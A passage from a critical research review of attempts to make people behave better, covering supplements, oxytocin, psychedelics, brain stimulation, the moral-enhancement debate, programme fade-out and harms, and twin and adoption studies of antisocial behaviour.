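Raine and Saven (2026), in *Research Review*, pooled 25 randomised trials with 2,889 participants, mostly children, who typically took supplements for about four months. Antisocial behaviour fell by 0.13 SD. When they added trials that measured aggression, the effect across 36 trials was 0.22 SD, but it varied so much that they estimate the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between a worsening of 0.22 SD and an improvement of 0.66 SD. *The Efficacy of Nutritional Interventions in Reducing Childhood/Youth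 Aggressive and Antisocial Behavior*, a review by a different group, found similar average effects of 0.33 SD for aggression and 0.15 SD for antisocial behaviour.

Raine and Saven convert 0.13 SD into an odds ratio of 0.78 and describe it as a 22% lower probability of antisocial behaviour, but it is a 22% reduction in the odds. If half of the untreated children misbehaved, about 44% of the treated ones would, which is a 12% reduction in probability. Their data also contain some warning signs. Effects were smaller in newer trials, in longer trials, and in trials that counted everyone assigned, including dropouts. One would expect longer trials to show larger effects if the supplements gradually rebuild brain cells. Children already on medication did not benefit.

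Only Raine's laboratory has checked whether the benefit lasts after the supplements stop. In Mauritius, children's behaviour was still 0.59 SD better six months later, and young offenders in Singapore were 0.43 SD better after nine months. In the United States, the benefit was 0.36 SD after three months and no longer significant after nine. Trials with children in Singapore and Hong Kong found no lasting benefit. Raine and Saven suggest this is because children there already eat plenty of fish, but that doesn't explain why the young offenders in Singapore improved. Oddly, some effects months after treatment were also several times the average effect during it. Other laboratories will need to repeat these results before anyone can rely on them. Still, supplements are cheap and safe enough that even a small real effect could make them worthwhile.

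### Oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone that helps trigger labour and the release of breast milk, and helps some animals bond with their mates and young. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting. In their trust game, 29 men who had inhaled oxytocin sent strangers 17% more money on average than 29 who had inhaled a placebo. Nearly half of the oxytocin group sent everything they had, compared with a fifth of the placebo group. The p-value was 0.03, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would have given about 0.06.

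Hundreds of studies of the spray followed, and many reported striking results. In one, participants put confidential information about themselves in an envelope and chose whether to seal it before handing it over. Those who had inhaled oxytocin were far more likely to leave it open. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues repeated this experiment twice and ruled out a large effect (*Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, 2015). *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes a 2015 review that counted six failures to replicate the original finding and concluded that the evidence did not reliably link oxytocin to trust.

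Defenders of the original result could object that the later experiments had left out a brief meeting between the players before the game. *Oxytocin and Trust*, by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, discusses the much larger replication that they published with Fehr in 2020 to settle the matter. They registered their plans in advance, included the meeting and had a better than 95% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. Oxytocin did not increase trust, and they wrote that the general hypothesis "can no longer be endorsed". Charlotte Kroll and colleagues then ran another replication and combined the results of the two. Across 532 people, any effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

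In 2020 Declerck and colleagues noticed that oxytocin might still increase trust in people who are usually distrustful, provided the players did not meet. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested this in a new registered study of 359 distrustful men, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. Those who inhaled the hormone sent about 15% more money, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*.

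This is better evidence than the original study, but it doesn't yet establish that oxytocin works selectively. The trial included no trusting men for comparison, and among the distrustful men, the least trusting did not respond more strongly than the rest. Kroll and colleagues also found no influence of baseline trust. Other researchers have proposed that oxytocin's effect depends on other factors. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust in members of one's own group but not in outsiders. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports a study in which the hormone's effect on donations depended on how much adversity the men had faced as children. Some of these differences may be real, but others may be chance results of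 testing many subgroups.

Even if the latest result holds up, it concerns trust, not kindness, in a single game played soon after a single dose.

### MDMA, psychedelics and brain stimulation

MDMA, or ecstasy, makes nerve cells release large amounts of serotonin and raises oxytocin in the blood. In a 2014 study of 32 volunteers by Cédric Hysek and colleagues, it increased empathy for other people's feelings and made the men more generous in a money-sharing task. It also made participants worse at recognising fear, anger and sadness in faces. In a later experiment by Anthony Gabay and colleagues, 20 men on MDMA cooperated more with partners who had proved trustworthy, but not with partners who had cheated them. These effects appeared during the hours the drug was active.

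Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin act mainly on one type of serotonin receptor. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues found in 2017 that psilocybin made 32 volunteers share others' feelings more strongly without changing their answers to moral dilemmas. There is some evidence of longer effects. Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin to 75 people who were also taking up meditation and other spiritual practices. Six months later, those given high doses reported more prosocial attitudes and behaviour than those given a very low dose. But most people can tell when they have taken a high dose, so their expectations may have influenced their reports.

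The most common form of brain stimulation in this research passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the nerve cells underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Michel Maréchal and colleagues applied it to the right prefrontal cortex of 145 people, who were then paid according to the die rolls they reported. Stimulation reduced cheating, but only among people who seemed torn between honesty and profit, and not when the money went to somebody else. Christian Ruff and colleagues tested about 60 women and found that stimulating a nearby area made them share more when the other player could punish them and less when the other player could not.

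Studies of brain stimulation and aggression are mostly small and rely on what people say about themselves. Olivia Choy, Raine and Roy Hamilton gave 81 adults one session of real or sham stimulation. Those who received the real current said they would be less likely to commit an assault in an imagined scenario than those who received the sham. A Spanish study of 41 violent prisoners found lower scores on an aggression questionnaire after three sessions. The direct effect of a session on nerve cells usually fades within an hour or two, and nobody has shown that a course of sessions prevents violent crime.

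### Would it count as moral improvement?

The drugs with the best evidence make people less impulsive or less irritable. Others weaken a particular drive. In a Swedish trial of 52 men attracted to children, a drug that suppresses testosterone lowered the estimated risk of offending within two weeks. No drug is known to give people a particular value, such as honesty or concern for strangers.

This is not surprising given how drugs work. A person's belief that it is wrong to cheat presumably depends on a specific pattern of connections between many nerve cells, built up through experience. A drug acts on every cell that has the right receptors, whatever that cell is doing. It can strengthen or weaken a process that the brain uses for many purposes, but it can't target a single belief. Nick Bostrom's proposal to give emulations the digital equivalent of drugs would face the same obstacle. As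 with CBT, the people who stand to gain most from drugs are those whose violence works against their own goals.

Philosophers have nevertheless argued since 2008 about whether people should use such methods to become morally better, which they call moral enhancement. Thomas Douglas made a modest case for it. He pointed out that some emotions, such as a violent temper or an aversion to people of another race, interfere with good reasoning and with good motives like sympathy. He saw no general objection to letting people weaken such emotions in themselves if they could do so safely, since they would then have better motives. A 2012 experiment by Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues offers slight support. Among 36 white volunteers, the blood-pressure drug propranolol reduced bias on a test of automatic associations with race but did not change the attitudes they expressed openly.

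Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu went much further, writing in 2008 that safe and effective biological methods of moral improvement should be compulsory. They argued that it is far easier to do great harm than great good, and that technology increasingly allows a few people to kill millions. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups and respond poorly to distant strangers and future generations. They thought education had improved people too slowly, so they wanted urgent research into biological methods.

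John Harris objected that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, which he called the "freedom to fall", adapting a phrase from Milton. People who could not do wrong would deserve no credit for behaving well. He also argued that the targeted emotions have good uses. Anger can lead a man to beat his wife, but it can also lead him to defend someone else's wife. Harris preferred education and methods that improve reasoning. Persson and Savulescu replied that some people are already so gentle that they would never seriously consider assault, and nobody thinks them less free for it. Their reply seems right for any drug tested so far, since many people on methylphenidate still commit crimes. Harris's objection is stronger against Savulescu and Persson's thought experiment about a machine that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit a serious crime.

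Other critics doubt that the drugs would make people more moral at all. In 2017 Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed the main candidates, including oxytocin, antidepressants, stimulants and brain stimulation, and concluded that their effects were too blunt and too uncertain for this purpose. One difficulty is that people disagree about which changes would be improvements. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Whether someone sees that as better or worse judgment depends on whether they think it is wrong to use people in that way or think the numbers should decide.

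This criticism is most damaging to Persson and Savulescu, because they need methods that would make people care about strangers and future generations, or at least stop the few who might want to kill millions, and someone who plans an attack for years is not acting on impulse. Douglas's argument depends on much less. A man who keeps hitting his partner in fits of rage and wishes he didn't has a clear reason to take a drug that reliably calms him, even if it leaves his values unchanged.

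## Why effects shrink, vanish or reverse

In the Australian sertraline trial, the men on the placebo calmed down about as much as the men on the drug. Disappointments like this are common. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), the sociologist Peter Rossi condensed two decades of research on social programmes into a few half-serious laws. Under his iron law, we should expect a large social programme to have no effect. Under his stainless steel law, the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. Rossi said this was slightly exaggerated, and the Liberian trial is one of several exceptions. Programmes disappoint for different reasons. Some only seemed to work because of how researchers tested them. Others worked only for a while or on a small scale, and a few left people worse off than they would have been without help.

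### Weak comparisons

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends on what the control group gets. A passive control group gets nothing or a place on a waiting list, while an active one gets something else that takes similar time and attention, such as a support group. *Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* (Yoon, Slade and Fazel, 2017) pooled 37 randomised trials with 2,761 prisoners and found that therapy improved depression, anxiety and similar problems by 0.50 SD on average. The effect was 0.77 SD in trials where the control group got nothing, 0.71 SD where it was on a waiting list, and 0.21 SD (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.41) where it got another therapy or the prison's usual care.

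Passive controls can inflate an effect. A prisoner who spends ten weeks with a kind therapist gets company and a break from his cell, and may feel better for those reasons alone. He also knows the therapist hopes he has improved, which may influence his questionnaire answers. A prisoner on the waiting list gets none of this and may put off tackling his problems until his turn comes.

The smaller figure can also mislead, because a support group may itself help. A prison that offers no help might gain more than 0.21 SD by introducing therapy. However, Yoon and colleagues found signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished among the trials with passive controls, but not among those with active controls. Among the waiting-list trials, the larger ones also reported smaller effects. The initial benefit, whatever its size, didn't last. In the five trials that checked after six months, the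 average effect was 0.06 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

Most of these trials measured distress, and Yoon and colleagues left out trials that measured only reoffending. But many trials of meditation and empathy training have the same problem, because they also rely on passive controls and self-reports.

### Inventors who test their own programmes

Developers of a programme often run its trials, and these tend to report larger effects than independent trials do. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, compared trials of four programmes, including a parenting course and an anti-bullying scheme, and noted that independent researchers had found much smaller benefits than the developers had. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, found the same in education, where studies that a developer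 had run or paid for reported effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same programme.

Criminologists have two main explanations for why developers get better results. On the "high fidelity" view, developers make sure that staff deliver the programme properly. On the "cynical" view, they analyse and report the data in ways that favour the programme, perhaps without realising. Both could be true. Wolf and colleagues found signs that developers more often withhold disappointing results, which good delivery can't explain. Effects were smaller in the prison therapy trials that checked whether therapists had followed the method, although this may only mean that careful researchers check more things.

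Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object that independent evaluators have biases too, since debunking a popular programme gets them attention. They cite a 1970s experiment on police patrols in Kansas City. Robberies fell substantially where patrols increased, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the fall to be statistically significant. The evaluators reported that patrols made no difference, which by Sherman and Strang's account misled the field for almost two decades.

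Sherman and Strang also offer their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims, as a counterexample. When they analysed four trials in Canberra, they judged only one a success. In seven British trials that they developed and Joanna Shapland evaluated independently, offenders had 27% fewer reconvictions. But Shapland added that analysis on Sherman's recommendation, after he had read a draft of her report. The episode is therefore better evidence that the roles of developer and evaluator are hard to separate than that independent evaluators report more favourable results. Developers do sometimes publish unfavourable results, as the Fast Track team did when their programme's benefits had disappeared by age 31.

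### A famous honesty effect

Research on honesty has the clearest case of an effect that was probably never there. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people cheat less on a form if they sign a promise to tell the truth at the top, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to remind people of their morals before they answered. Moving the signature cost nothing, and governments around the world tried it.

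The laboratory evidence came from two experiments with about 30 people in each group, one of which found an effect of 1.05 SD. Five of the original researchers and two colleagues later tested the idea again. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, including 1,235 in a close repeat of the first experiment. None of the six found any benefit. The team also re-examined the original field experiment, in which 13,488 insurance customers reported their cars' mileage. Before anyone signed anything, the cars in one group had been driven about 15,000 miles more on average than those in the other, a difference that random assignment was very unlikely to have produced. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, later reported that someone had fabricated the insurance data and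 that a different person had tampered with the data from the first laboratory experiment. The journal has retracted the original paper.

Promises may still have some effect. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who could evade tax in an online game for real money. Ten of the oaths increased the tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and those that mentioned the specific behaviour worked best. This is far better evidence than the original experiments, but it only covers a choice people made moments after taking the oath.

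### Fade-out

Even when a programme works, its effect usually shrinks afterwards. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, examined 87 randomised trials of programmes for children and teenagers, about half of which aimed at social and emotional skills. The average effect was 0.30 SD when the programmes ended, 0.21 SD six to twelve months later, and 0.07 SD after one to two years. For the first of these follow-ups, they estimate that

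later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × initial effect.

An initial effect of 0.60 SD therefore predicts a later effect of 0.34 SD, while an initial effect of 0.15 SD predicts 0.13 SD. Small effects seem to last better because the constant, 0.06, makes up more of the total. The constant may represent benefits that the first test missed, or quirks of particular studies.

In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues found that social and emotional gains faded about as fast as academic gains of the same initial size over the first six to twelve months. After that, the social and emotional gains did slightly worse, if anything. The data came from 86 trials with 56,662 participants. Many researchers had hoped that social and emotional gains would last longer, because few schools teach children to manage their tempers, whereas all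 schools teach reading and counting, so untreated children soon learn those skills anyway.

Researchers also cannot predict which gains will last. Watts and colleagues tested the children's age, the length of the programme, whether it involved parents and several other features as predictors, but these explained very little. Of 199 initial effects above 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk within a year, and those 37 had nothing obvious in common.

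Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, explain how an effect can vanish without anyone losing what they learned. Their main example is a preschool maths course for poor children in Buffalo and Boston. At the end of preschool, the children who took it were 0.63 SD ahead of the controls. By the end of first grade the gap had shrunk to about 40% of its original size, and by fourth grade it was almost gone. The children who took the course kept improving, but the others improved faster because school was now teaching them what the first group already knew. Forgetting explained about a quarter of the fade-out in the first year.

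In crime, untreated people catch up with treated people mostly by growing older, as the control group in Fast Track may have done. Bailey and colleagues argue that effects last only when training improves a skill that can be changed, that matters for the rest of life, and that people would not otherwise acquire. Self-control meets the first two conditions, but most people acquire it without training.

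People also go back to the surroundings that shaped their behaviour. A boy who learns to stay calm in a counsellor's office still has to walk home past the boys who hit him. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues found that the maths gains faded faster where children learned more the following year, so poor later schooling doesn't seem to explain the fading. For offenders, however, surroundings may matter a great deal. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina destroyed many of the neighbourhoods that prisoners from New Orleans would have returned to. David Kirk found that those who had to settle in a different area were about 15 percentage points less likely to be back in prison within a year.

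Bailey and colleagues list treatments for antisocial behaviour and CBT for adults among the possible exceptions to fade-out. In some trials of these treatments, the effect was as large years later as it was at first. The Liberian men, whose therapy still seemed to be working after ten years, fit this pattern. But Bailey and colleagues warn that in long follow-ups of CBT, the developers of the treatment often help evaluate it, and it is often unclear whether they have reported every outcome.

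Some programmes affect adult life even though the gains in childhood fade. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 29 childhood programmes whose participants were followed into adulthood. The average adult effect was about 0.04 SD. At that size, a randomly chosen participant has about a 51% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen control. A benefit this small may still repay the cost of a cheap programme, but it wouldn't be noticeable in an individual.

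### Scale and scope

A programme that works for a hundred people may not work for ten thousand. The first trial usually has the keenest staff and the closest attention from the people who designed it. As the programme grows, its managers have to hire more people, and the best candidates already work there.

Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, think this may have happened to Becoming a Man, whose later trials in Chicago were less successful than its first two. Good counsellors need skills that few people have, and as far as Bhatt and colleagues know, the charity did not raise pay much to attract more of them. It is also hard to tell new counsellors what to copy. The charity's own measures of how well counsellors delivered the programme were only weakly related to one another, and some pairs negatively. The decline itself is uncertain, because the data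 from the later years are consistent both with no effect and with the same effect as before.

Bhatt and colleagues are more concerned with what they call scope, the share of a person's relevant decisions that a programme can influence. Their example is putting fruit where the sweets used to be in school cafeterias. One study found that this raised the healthy share of what children ate there from 33% to 36%. Any school could make this change for almost nothing, but if children eat a quarter of their meals at school, the healthy share of their whole diet rises by less than one percentage point. Even that may be an overestimate, because Cornell University later found that Brian Wansink, who co-wrote the study, had committed academic misconduct in other work.

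Scope is largest when a single decision determines the outcome, as with registering as an organ donor. Treating people well depends on thousands of decisions, made at home, at work and in traffic, often in a hurry. A programme can influence many of them only if they have something in common, such as a habit of seeing every challenge as a threat. Becoming a Man tries to change that habit, which may be why its first trials found such large effects. But changing how a boy interprets other people takes a skilled person, so the programmes with the greatest scope are often the hardest to expand.

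According to Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation*, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson argued in 2023 that the most rigorous trials in criminal justice often find no effect, that the effects they do find rarely last, and that successes seldom replicate. She thinks this is because many social forces keep a person's life on its course, and changing one leaves the rest in place.

Summer jobs for teenagers are the best counterexample. In 2012 Chicago chose at random which of 1,634 young people from violent neighbourhoods to offer an eight-week part-time job with an adult mentor. Sara Heller reported that those offered a job had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime over 16 months. Most of the fall came after the jobs had ended, so keeping teenagers busy doesn't fully explain it. Alicia Sasser Modestino found a 35% fall in violent-crime charges in Boston, and Heller later found large drops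 in criminal justice involvement in new trials in Chicago and Philadelphia. In New York, where a lottery had decided nearly 300,000 applications, Alexander Gelber and colleagues found that the winners were less likely to go to prison and less likely to die over the following years.

Summer jobs programmes may work in other cities because they rely less on rare talent than counselling does. A city needs employers willing to hire teenagers and adults to check on them. The benefits are narrow, though. Jonathan Davis and Heller followed two groups in Chicago for two to three years and found no improvement in schooling or employment, and property crime, if anything, rose. Nobody is sure why the jobs reduce violence.

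### Programmes that did harm

Most programmes that fail have no effect, but a few appear to have made people worse. The best-known case is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939. The researchers matched 506 boys into pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the boys' homes about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp.

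Joan McCord traced the men some thirty years later. Two thirds of those who had received help told her that it had done them good. But records showed that as many of them had committed crimes as in the control group, and that they were more likely to have committed more than one. They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died had died younger. McCord compared the groups on many measures, so some of these differences could be chance. A 2019 follow-up by Brandon Welsh and colleagues found records for 96% of the men, most of whom had died by then. It found no difference in how long the two groups had lived, which removes one of the reported harms but leaves the others unresolved.

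McCord came to suspect that the summer camps had done the harm. In pairs where the treated boy had been to camp more than once and only one of the two boys turned out badly, it was the treated boy about ten times as often as his match. The counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and may have chosen the ones they worried about most. But each of those boys had been matched with a similar boy in the control group, so the counsellors' choices can't easily explain a tenfold difference.

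Thomas Dishion proposed that group programmes can backfire because teenagers reward each other's bad behaviour, which he called deviancy training. In the 1990s he and David Andrews randomly assigned 119 high-risk families in Oregon to different programmes, some of which brought the teenagers together in groups to learn self-control. A year later, the teenagers from these groups smoked more than the controls and their teachers rated their behaviour as worse. Dishion had also filmed pairs of boys talking. Delinquent boys laughed when a friend talked about breaking rules, while other boys tended to ignore such talk, and the boys whose friends laughed later behaved worse. In a group, this kind of reward may come every few minutes, compared with perhaps once an hour for a counsellor's praise of good behaviour.

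Evidence from juvenile prisons supports the idea. Patrick Bayer and colleagues followed more than 8,000 young offenders in Florida and found that those who had already committed burglary were more likely to do it again if they had served time with other burglars. The same held for several other crimes. The study found little sign of an effect on those with no history of the crime, which suggests that inmates encouraged one another to repeat crimes they had already committed more than to try new ones. *Reducing the Harm*, by Lowenkamp, Smith and Bechtel, also suggests that putting low-risk offenders in programmes with high-risk ones may increase reoffending among the low-risk group.

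Yet most group programmes don't backfire. Bahr Weiss and colleagues reviewed the research on antisocial youths in 2005 and found that group treatment was no more harmful than individual treatment. The Liberian men improved even though they met in groups of twenty criminals. The outcome may depend largely on whether the leader controls the conversation and how much time participants spend together without the leader, as boys do at a summer camp.

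Scared Straight tried to deter teenagers from crime by taking them into prisons, where inmates serving long sentences shouted at them about violence and rape. A 1978 documentary made the idea famous. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later reviewed nine randomised trials with 946 young people. In the seven trials they could pool, the odds of a new offence were about 1.7 times as high for those who went on a visit. If half of the controls reoffended, 63% of the visitors would have done so. The trials were small and all dated from before 1993, but their results were fairly consistent and gave little support for the visits. Researchers don't know why the visits did harm. Some boys may have taken the threats as a dare, or admired the inmates. The visits continued anyway, and a television series about them began in 2011.

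A larger and more recent case comes from England and Wales, where prisons began running a group CBT course for sex offenders in the early 1990s. The men discussed their crimes in detail and practised seeing them from the victim's side. In 2017 Aidan Mews and colleagues at the Ministry of Justice compared 2,562 men who had taken the course with 13,219 who had not. Over about eight years, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, against 8.0% of the others. The government had replaced the course by the time it published the results. The researchers suggested that hearing other men's stories may have made offending seem normal, or even given the men new contacts.

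The evaluation was not a randomised trial. The researchers matched the groups on 87 factors, but prison records contain little information about the strength of a man's sexual interest in children, and staff may have sent the more worrying men on the course. This could explain the extra two percentage points. It is harder to believe that the course did much good and the matching hid it. Other treatment may work better. Theresa Gannon and colleagues pooled studies of many programmes in 2019 and found that 9.5% of treated sex offenders reoffended sexually, compared with 14.1% of untreated ones. Most of those studies were not randomised either.

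### Treating psychopathy

Therapy that teaches people to understand others carries a particular risk with psychopaths, who may use what they learn to manipulate people. Many psychologists came to believe this happened at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. From the mid-1960s, patients there lived in a therapeutic community they largely ran themselves, with up to 80 hours of group therapy a week and little contact with professional staff. Doctors gave some of them LSD and other drugs to break down their defences, and locked small groups together naked for days in a windowless room. Patients could not refuse to take part.

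In a 1992 evaluation, Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier compared men who had spent at least two years in the programme with similar offenders who had mostly gone to prison instead, and followed them for about ten years. The table shows how many committed a new violent offence.

| | Oak Ridge programme | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic offenders | 77% | 55% |
| Other offenders | 22% | 39% |

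The programme seemed to make no difference on average, but it appeared to help the men who were not psychopathic and to harm those who were. Rice and her colleagues suggested that both groups had learned to read feelings and talk about emotions, but that most men used these skills to get along with people while the psychopaths used them to exploit others.

The explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The men weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers scored them for psychopathy from old files. We can also learn little about ordinary therapy from a programme so abusive that an Ontario court later held the province and two of the doctors liable to former patients. Karen D'Silva and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in 2004 and concluded that research had not shown that treatment makes psychopaths worse. Most of the studies had no adequate comparison group, so they couldn't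 show that treatment helps either.

The most hopeful evidence comes from the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, which takes boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons cannot manage. Its staff believe that punishment can make such boys more defiant, which brings more punishment, until they have nothing left to lose. So they rate each boy's behaviour every day, let him earn privileges for the next day, and keep talking to him when he is locked up for violence. Michael Caldwell and colleagues studied 141 boys with strong psychopathic traits. In the two years after release, boys who had received the usual treatment elsewhere were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence as boys treated at Mendota.

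The evidence from Mendota has weaknesses too. The boys were not randomly assigned, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Caldwell worked at the centre, so the developer effect may apply. The method relies more on rewarding good behaviour than on teaching boys to feel for others, which may be why it avoided whatever went wrong at Oak Ridge. Better trials could settle some of this, but almost none exist. Yoon and colleagues searched for randomised trials of therapy in prisons and found that none of those treating psychopathy had used a standard psychological measure of improvement.

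## Inherited differences, and choosing people instead of changing them

People differ from birth, and genes seem to account for about half of the differences in antisocial behaviour. Two brothers can grow up in the same house and go through the same programme, and one may still end up in prison. This evidence isn't enough to conclude, as some writers do, that upbringing hardly matters. But if people differ in lasting ways, we can also get good behaviour by choosing people instead of changing them. For example, an employer who wants honest staff can look for people who are already honest.

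### How twin studies work

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. Researchers use this to divide the differences between people into three parts. Heritability is the share due to genetic differences. The shared environment is whatever makes siblings who grow up together alike, such as their parents' usual way of raising them, family income and neighbourhood. The third part is everything else that makes siblings differ, including friends, accidents and errors in the questionnaires.

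If the correlation between identical twins is *I* and the correlation between non-identical twins is *N*, the simplest estimates are:

heritability = 2 × (*I* − *N*)

shared environment = 2 × *N* − *I*

the rest = 1 − *I*

In *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems in childhood*, Wesseldijk, Bartels and colleagues (2017) applied a more elaborate version of this method to 17,513 pairs of Dutch twins.

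| Age | Who answered the questions | Identical twins | Non-identical twins | Genes | Shared environment | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Mother | 0.88 | 0.66 | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| 13–18 | The twins | 0.50 | 0.25 | 49% | none | 51% |
| Adult (average 29) | The twins | 0.42 | 0.25 | 43% | none | 57% |

The effect of the shared environment seems to disappear in the teenage years, but the people answering the questions also changed. A mother who is quick to see bad behaviour will probably see it in both twins, which makes them look more alike and inflates the estimate of the shared environment's effect. For adults, the simple formula gives an effect of 8%, but the researchers left it out of their final model because it was not statistically significant.

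Earlier meta-analyses, which Wesseldijk and colleagues summarise, show a smaller decline. They put heritability at 32–60% in children, 45–50% in teenagers and 49% in adults, and the influence of the shared environment at 10–20%, 10–17% and 14% in the same groups. For prosocial behaviour, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin reported in 2006 that the shared environment accounted for 47% of the differences at age two and only 3% at age seven. Parents rated the children at both ages, so a change of rater can't explain that drop.

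The figures also depend on the kind of behaviour. *Investigating the impact of lumping heterogenous conduct problems* reports that genes explain up to 65% of the differences in aggression, and that the environment matters more for rule-breaking. Callousness may be even more heritable, as *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites an estimate of 67% among seven-year-olds.

Even so, a child's future behaviour is hard to predict. In the Dutch data, genes accounted for 96% of the link between conduct problems in childhood and antisocial behaviour in adulthood, but the correlation was only 0.22. Behaviour at age ten therefore explained about 5% of the differences in antisocial behaviour between adults.

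### How far to trust the estimates

The most common objection to twin studies is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Steven Byrnes, who uses this evidence in thinking about AI with human-like social drives, replies in *Heritability* that this is a problem only if parents treat the twins alike because they know they are identical. If two boys get similar treatment because they behave similarly, the method correctly counts the effect as genetic. Researchers have also studied twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical, and the results mostly support the method.

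Genes that matter only in combination make non-identical twins less alike than the formula assumes, because these twins share about half of their variable genes but only about a quarter of the pairs. This inflates the estimate of heritability and hides some of the effect of shared environment. Couples who resemble each other genetically have the opposite effect, because their non-identical twins share more than half of their variable genes. Byrnes thinks combinations matter a great deal for personality and behaviour, and that they help explain why studies that measure DNA directly can find a heritability of 5% or less where twin studies find about 50%.

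*Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, a response to a 2002 meta-analysis of 51 twin and adoption studies, argues that flaws in these methods leave no good evidence for genetic influence. That seems too strong, because adoption studies make different assumptions from twin studies and also find an influence. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a study by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues of 18,070 Swedish adoptees, which scored each adoptee's biological and adoptive relatives on crime, addiction and similar problems. Adoptees had higher odds of a conviction if biological relatives they had never lived with had higher risk scores (odds ratio 1.5).

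The same study also suggests that families matter, since the odds ratio for adoptive relatives was 1.3 to 1.4. Adoption studies may understate the effect of families because agencies turn away the worst applicants. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (1994) warned against treating weak correlations between adoptive parents and children as evidence that parents don't pass on criminality through upbringing.

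### What a small shared environment shows

If the shared environment is small, ordinary differences between homes explain little of how adults differ. Knowing whether a man's parents were strict or relaxed, or moved house a lot, would barely help predict whether he breaks the law. Parents may also treat siblings differently, which would count in "the rest", but Byrnes cites a review that found no clear effect from any measured difference of this kind, including treatment by parents.

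"Little" could mislead here, because shares of variance make effects look smaller than they are. If the shared environment accounts for 14% of the variance, a child whose family environment is one standard deviation (SD) better than average will on average behave √0.14, or 0.37, SD better. That is about as large as the immediate effect of parent training, though achieving it would take a big change in a family.

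*Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests such a change in Sweden. It compares full siblings, one adopted and the other raised in the biological family, who had at least one biological parent with a record of crime, attempted or completed suicide, or mental illness. At least one partner had a criminal record in 42% of the biological couples and 5% of the adoptive couples. By the end of 2020, when the youngest siblings were about 40, 26.1% of those who were adopted and 34.0% of those who stayed had been convicted of a violent or property crime.

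That difference is equivalent to about 0.2 SD. Zhou, Larsson and colleagues (2025), in *Association between the childhood rearing environment and general and specific psychopathology factors*, used the same method on a similar group and found that the adoptees scored 0.26 SD lower on a measure of crime and substance misuse. These studies were not experiments, and parents may have kept the child they found easier, or the one they could not find a home for. Liao and colleagues got similar results for the firstborn children of very young mothers, who probably gave up the baby because of their own circumstances. Spending most of childhood in a new family therefore seems to reduce crime about as much as a good therapy programme does, but the benefit lasts for decades.

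Heritability also doesn't predict what would happen if conditions changed for everyone. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves and bullies children with red hair. Genes for red hair would be correlated with low IQ scores there, and a twin study would correctly find a genetic effect, but people could end that effect by treating the children decently. The US murder rate fell by more than half between 1991 and 2014, much too fast for genetic change to have caused it.

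### Children in Romanian institutions

Twin studies can't show the effect of conditions that hardly any of the twins experienced. Romania's state institutions under the communist government were an extreme example of such conditions. They held very large numbers of children, and the few staff had little time for each child.

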